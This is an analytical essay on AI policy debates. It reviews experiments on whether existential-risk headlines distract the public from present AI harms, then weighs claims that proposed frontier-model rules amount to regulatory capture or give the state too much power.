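Some critics think the public debate about AI focuses on the wrong risks. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". These critics argue that attention is limited, so time spent on extinction is taken from the harms AI already causes through biased decisions, false information and fake pornographic images. Some add that the focus on extinction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical systems than answer for the ones they sell.

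Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various effects of AI.

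The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how the same headlines changed their ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood in the next ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
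| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, though only the first is clearly significant after correcting for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 would support the critics and narrowly missed significance, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs.

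*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. People can also become more concerned about two problems at once, but a legislature cannot spend the same day on both. If a committee has 20 days for hearings on AI and gives five to loss of control, it has 15 left for everything else, however worried its members are about discrimination. Research grants and newspaper space are limited in the same way. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

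Researchers would need to track hearings, bills and grants over several years to test the rest of the claim, checking whether work on present harms shrank as interest in extinction grew. That work might not shrink, because worry about extinction could bring new money and new politicians to AI policy, and one law can cover both kinds of harm, as the EU's AI Act does.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners on catastrophic risk may benefit from the public's present worries more than they distract from them.

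### Whether the rules protect large companies

In 2026 the suspicion that talk of catastrophe serves AI companies became a public dispute. Anthropic had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive wanted independent experts to test the most capable models and a government agency to have the power to block them, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

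David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI "czar", called this strategy "regulatory capture", the term for a powerful company shaping regulation to serve itself (*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Fortune, 2026). In September, Sacks also asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). The suspicion also exists on the left. In the left-wing *New Republic*, Noah writes that AI needs regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

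The economic argument behind the charge is sound. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 25 per cent for one that earns $20 million. The small company might close, leaving the large one with one fewer competitor.

The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, although both changes had faded by the end of the year. The new AI laws are too recent for similar evidence, and most of them impose different requirements from the privacy law.

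The main counter-argument is that lawmakers can exempt small companies. For a company above California's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same $5 million would be at most 1 per cent of revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the cost of the most advanced systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counts only five to ten American companies that make them. A company with that much to spend can probably afford testing too. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

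A threshold only partly solves the problem. A start-up that grows just past it takes on all the duties at once, while competing with companies a hundred times its size. Training also gets cheaper, so a fixed computing-power threshold will gradually cover smaller developers. LawAI, an AI law research organisation, recommends updating thresholds over time. It compares them to speed limits, which are always somewhat arbitrary but keep a rule narrow.

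Whether the rules would favour Anthropic depends on the rule. The largest companies could most easily afford expensive audits. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposes limits on how fast AI may improve itself. These would bind the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up, so they seem unlikely to entrench a leader. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic, but competitors might dislike it either because it was unfair to them or because it would work.

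Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft bill as too weak. Noah's remedy, to have someone else design the rules, would help against both weak rules and rules that are needlessly expensive for competitors.

In answer to Sacks's question about permission, a company can slow down whenever it likes, but if its rivals carry on, it loses customers and the world is little safer. Anthropic has taken some useful steps alone, such as giving outside evaluators access like that of its own staff, but these do not bind anyone else. Amodei also warned in his November essay that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

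### Whether the rules give the state too much power

An agency that can block an unsafe model could also block one because its developer had offended the president. During the dispute in August, Amodei called it a "false choice" to say that a country must either spread AI widely or use regulation to concentrate it in the hands of a few companies and politicians. He pointed out that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a way to restrain corporate power. But a rule that restrains a company can still give officials too much discretion.

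Officials would still have discretion without a new law, as the American government showed in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. A law could limit such powers by defining the danger that triggers them and requiring officials to give written reasons.

Any check on officials' power would still have to allow for emergencies. If officials must convince a court before they act, a dangerous model may spread before the judges rule. Without court review, however, a temporary order can become permanent, as Cremer and Kemp fear. One compromise is to let officials stop a release immediately, but for only two weeks unless a court extends the order. The order would be of little use if the developer had already published the model for anyone to download, so officials would also need to see the test results before release.
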